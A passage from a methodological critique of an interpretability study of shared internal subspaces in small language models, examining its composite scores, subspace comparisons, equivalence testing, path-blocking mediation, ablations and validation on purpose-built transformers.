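| Distributed | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.473 |

The study attributes the differences between the last two columns to rounding. Rounding cannot explain the difference for Distributed, because the smallest values that round to its three parts are 0.475, 0.515 and 0.415, and their average of 0.468 rounds to 0.47. For the other designs, rounding could explain the printed composite only if all three parts were at the very bottom of their ranges. The discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but they suggest that the composites were not calculated from the same numbers as their parts.

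There is a larger discrepancy in the reported error rates, which measure how often the intervention does damage. A separate breakdown gives the recovered subspace a donor-copying rate of about 3% and an error rate of about 4% on outputs that should not change, but the table puts these rates at 15% and 12%. The breakdown may use a different set of transplants.

The composite also needs a baseline. If we leave the base run unchanged, target correctness is about 0, but locality and the copying score are both about 1, so the composite is 0.67. Local scores barely above this baseline, and Mixture and Distributed score below it.

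The same baseline affects the controls. Shared scores 0.88 when source and base come from the same family of tasks, 0.78 when they come from different families, and 0.53 with a random source matched for the size of the change. The researchers report that transplants between families often leave the base content intact and fail to produce the intended result. The composite can still reach 0.78 because, if locality and copying are perfect, a target correctness of only 0.34 is enough.

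Transplants between different roles within a task give a more direct result. Scores were between 0.81 and 0.88 when the code came from a state with the same role as the base state, but most were between 0 and 0.06 when the roles differed. If the transplant only pushed the model towards some other answer, the scores would not depend so strongly on whether the roles matched.

### The recovered subspace against the alternatives

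The researchers tested several other subspaces at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B to see whether they would do as well as the recovered one. One is a reference called J-space, which the study treats as a strong example of a reusable state. Another uses features from an SAE or a transcoder, a similar network that imitates an MLP layer instead of reconstructing its own input. A third is a random subspace that has the same rank as the recovered one and changes the state by the same amount.

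| Subspace | Transplantation score | Error on outputs that should not change |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | about 82 | – |
| Recovered subspace | about 80 | about 4% |
| SAE or transcoder features | about 62 | 11–12% |
| Output gradient | about 54 | 15% |
| PCA | no printed score | 19% |
| Random | about 41 | 27–28% |

The recovered subspace outperforms every generic alternative with a reported score, and it does the least damage of the five with a reported error rate. The random subspace already scores about 41, so the raw scores understate the recovered subspace's advantage. Relative to this random baseline, the SAE features achieve just over half of the recovered subspace's gain, and the output gradient achieves a third. The study ranks PCA below both the recovered subspace and J-space but doesn't report its score, so how it compares with the SAE features and the output gradient is unknown.

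These scores are approximate values read off plots. The statistical tests use the underlying data, and the gaps of 18 points or more are too large for reading errors to explain. Reading errors could explain a gap of two points, such as the one between J-space and the recovered subspace. The scores also come from only one layer of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used validation data to choose that layer because Shared had a large advantage in description length there. An SAE or PCA might have done better at another layer.

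The comparison also favoured the recovered subspace, which was trained to preserve responses to many operations and then scored on transplants across several operations. PCA, SAEs and output gradients are not optimised for this. The results count against the idea that any small or output-aligned subspace would suffice, but they do not show that this training method is better than another method with the same information. DAS, trained on transplants across the same operations, would have been a closer competitor. A whole-state transplant would also have shown whether transplanting the recovered subspace moves the output further than transplanting the network's entire state.

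### Calling two subspaces equivalent

The study describes the recovered subspace and J-space as practically equivalent, but marks the equivalence test between them as non-significant. These two statements conflict. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter, so a non-significant result means that the researchers have not ruled out such a difference. An ordinary test of difference instead assumes no difference, and a non-significant result does not reject that assumption.

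Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher first sets bounds within which a difference would be too small to matter, then tests whether the true difference is below the upper bound and, separately, whether it is above the lower bound. The researcher can conclude equivalence only if both tests are significant. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie within the bounds.

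Suppose the bounds are ±5 points and J-space leads by 2 points. If the standard error of the difference is 1 point, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and the two subspaces are equivalent by this standard. If the standard error is 3 points, the interval runs from −2.9 to 6.9, and the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

The "non-significant" label may belong to an ordinary test of difference, which would remove the contradiction but still not establish equivalence. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to state their bounds prominently and justify them. The study gives a margin of 0.02 for its divergence measure. If the same margin applied to transplantation scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a two-point lead would lie on the boundary, and the test would be very unlikely to succeed.

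The safest reading is that the study found no clear difference in transplantation between the two. Even firm evidence that their scores were equivalent would not show that their directions were the same. The two could still differ in what else they change, and the error rates above do not include J-space.

### Blocking the paths that carry the effect

A transplant can succeed through a route the model does not normally use. To address this, the researchers identified paths from the layers that write the code to later layers that read it, then blocked those paths and repeated the measurement. The mediated fraction is the share of the effect that disappears:

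mediated fraction = (effect with all paths open − effect with the path blocked) / effect with all paths open

If blocking a path reduces a transplant's effect on the output from 2 to 0.5, the mediated fraction is 0.75. In the study, this fraction is 0.749 for 25 paths aligned with the recovered subspace and 0.150 for 25 control paths. Each control path matches an aligned path in the distance between its layers, its rank, the size of its activations and how easily interventions there change the output. This rules out the explanation that blocking any path with these properties would reduce the effect by a similar amount.

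The selection of paths favours the first group. The researchers kept a path only if blocking it reduced the effect and restoring the code brought the effect back, and the control paths did not have to meet this condition. They set the threshold on validation data and froze it before the final test, which limits the problem, but one would still expect the selection alone to produce some difference between the groups.

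It is tempting to conclude that the paths carry three-quarters of the effect by themselves. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why this does not follow. Blocking a path removes its own effect, but also removes any effect that arises only when the path and the rest of the network act together. They call the second part an interaction:

interaction = effect of both − effect of the path alone − effect of the rest alone

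The numerator of the mediated fraction is the effect of both minus the effect of the rest alone. It therefore equals the effect of the path alone plus the interaction. In these three invented cases, the full effect is always 1:

| Case | Path alone | Rest alone | Interaction | Mediated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two effects simply add | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The rest amplifies the path | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
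| Each can replace the other | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

The first two paths have the same mediated fraction, although one produces three-quarters of the effect alone and the other a fifth. In the third case, the path could produce almost the whole effect, but its mediated fraction is low because the rest of the network can produce the effect without it. The control paths' mediated fraction of 0.150 is therefore not proof that they carry little of the effect.

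Such interactions can be large in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined a name mover head in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. Restoring this head alone in a run on a corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, but blocking it in a run on the intact prompt lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first when heads are restored one at a time, but twelfth when they are ranked by the effect of blocking them.

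The effects of separate blocks need not add up either. Blocking all 144 of the model's heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from blocking only the 26 heads in the known circuit. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* describes 0.749 as a mean over the 25 paths. If the researchers blocked the paths one at a time, the fractions sum to almost 19, so they cannot be separate shares of one effect, and the paths would have to overlap or depend on one another.

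The study also ran a test that combines removal with restoration, in which the recovered paths scored 0.683 and the control paths 0.121. The damage from removing a component correlated with the recovery from restoring it at about 0.92, and blocking the proposed route reduced this to about 0.09. Restoration can work even where a backup hides the effect of removal, so agreement between removal and restoration is better evidence than blocking alone. But a correlation depends on the order and spacing of the effects, not their absolute size, so it would remain high even if every removal had half the effect of the matching restoration.

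### Removing the subspace

For the necessity test, the researchers removed increasing fractions of the recovered subspace. Performance fell further as they removed more, but it fell much less when they removed random, neighbouring or shuffled subspaces. Controls with the same rank and sparsity did not reproduce the drop either, so the number of active dimensions does not explain it.

The effects of single dimensions are harder to interpret. The average effect was 1.98, about 24 times the 0.083 for random directions, but only 7 of the 64 dimensions met a criterion that corrected for multiple tests and required consistency between training runs. Any rotation of the 64 axes describes the same subspace, so two runs could find the same subspace with entirely different axes. The result therefore does not mean that seven dimensions would be enough.

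The study also includes the caveat that other routes may compensate when one is blocked or removed. Its evidence that the model uses the subspace is therefore stronger than its evidence that the subspace is necessary for the behaviour.

### Small networks of known structure

Nobody knows which of the four designs correctly describes Qwen or Llama, so the researchers built small transformers whose design they knew. Each had six layers and 256 dimensions and was built to force information through a Shared, Local, Mixture or Distributed route. They then applied their method to 16 of these networks, four of each kind, without including the design labels in its input.

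| True design | Networks | Identified correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | 4 | none |
| Local | 4 | 2 | one labelled Shared, one labelled Mixture |
| Mixture | 4 | 4 | none |
| Distributed | 4 | 4 | none |

Guessing would identify about four of the 16 correctly, so 14 is a good result. But the most important error is finding a shared state where there is none. This happened in one of the 12 networks that were not Shared (8.3%), above the researchers' limit of 5%. They report this criterion as only partly met.

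Twelve networks are too few to establish whether the error rate is low or high. With one error in 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 38%. Even no errors in 12 would have been compatible with a rate of up to 22%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the researchers would need 59 such networks with no errors.

Both errors also involve Local, which makes them more serious because Local is Shared's closest rival in the two language models. The method identified Local correctly only half the time. In the small networks, the correct design beat the runner-up by an average of 0.183 nats. Shared's lead over Local is only somewhat larger, at 0.216 on Qwen and 0.294 on Llama, and the scales may not be comparable between such different models.

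The exercise mainly tests the choice between designs. The recovered paths overlapped well with the true ones, scoring 0.87 where 1 is perfect, so the method did not just reach the right label by chance. But the exercise does not test whether the scores for SAEs, gradients and PCA rank those methods correctly, because that comparison used Qwen.

Small networks may also be easier to analyse than language models. Other researchers often use transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these and found practically no interactions in 99 of them, because each variable has its own subspace. A blocking test that works on these networks could still fail in a model with many interactions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a partial remedy called InterpBench, a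 collection of compiled networks retrained so that their weights and activations look more natural while their known circuits stay the same. The researchers trained the networks in *Hidden APIs in Language Models* instead of compiling them, but they still imposed the routes.

How a network acquires a property can also affect how easy the property is to detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability methods still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's ordinary training data, and usually much harder when the model had learned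 it from another model's outputs. These results do not predict the error rate for shared states, because a quirk is not an internal route. However, they make it risky to assume that a method that identifies 14 of 16 purpose-built networks would be equally accurate on a model whose structure arose during ordinary training.
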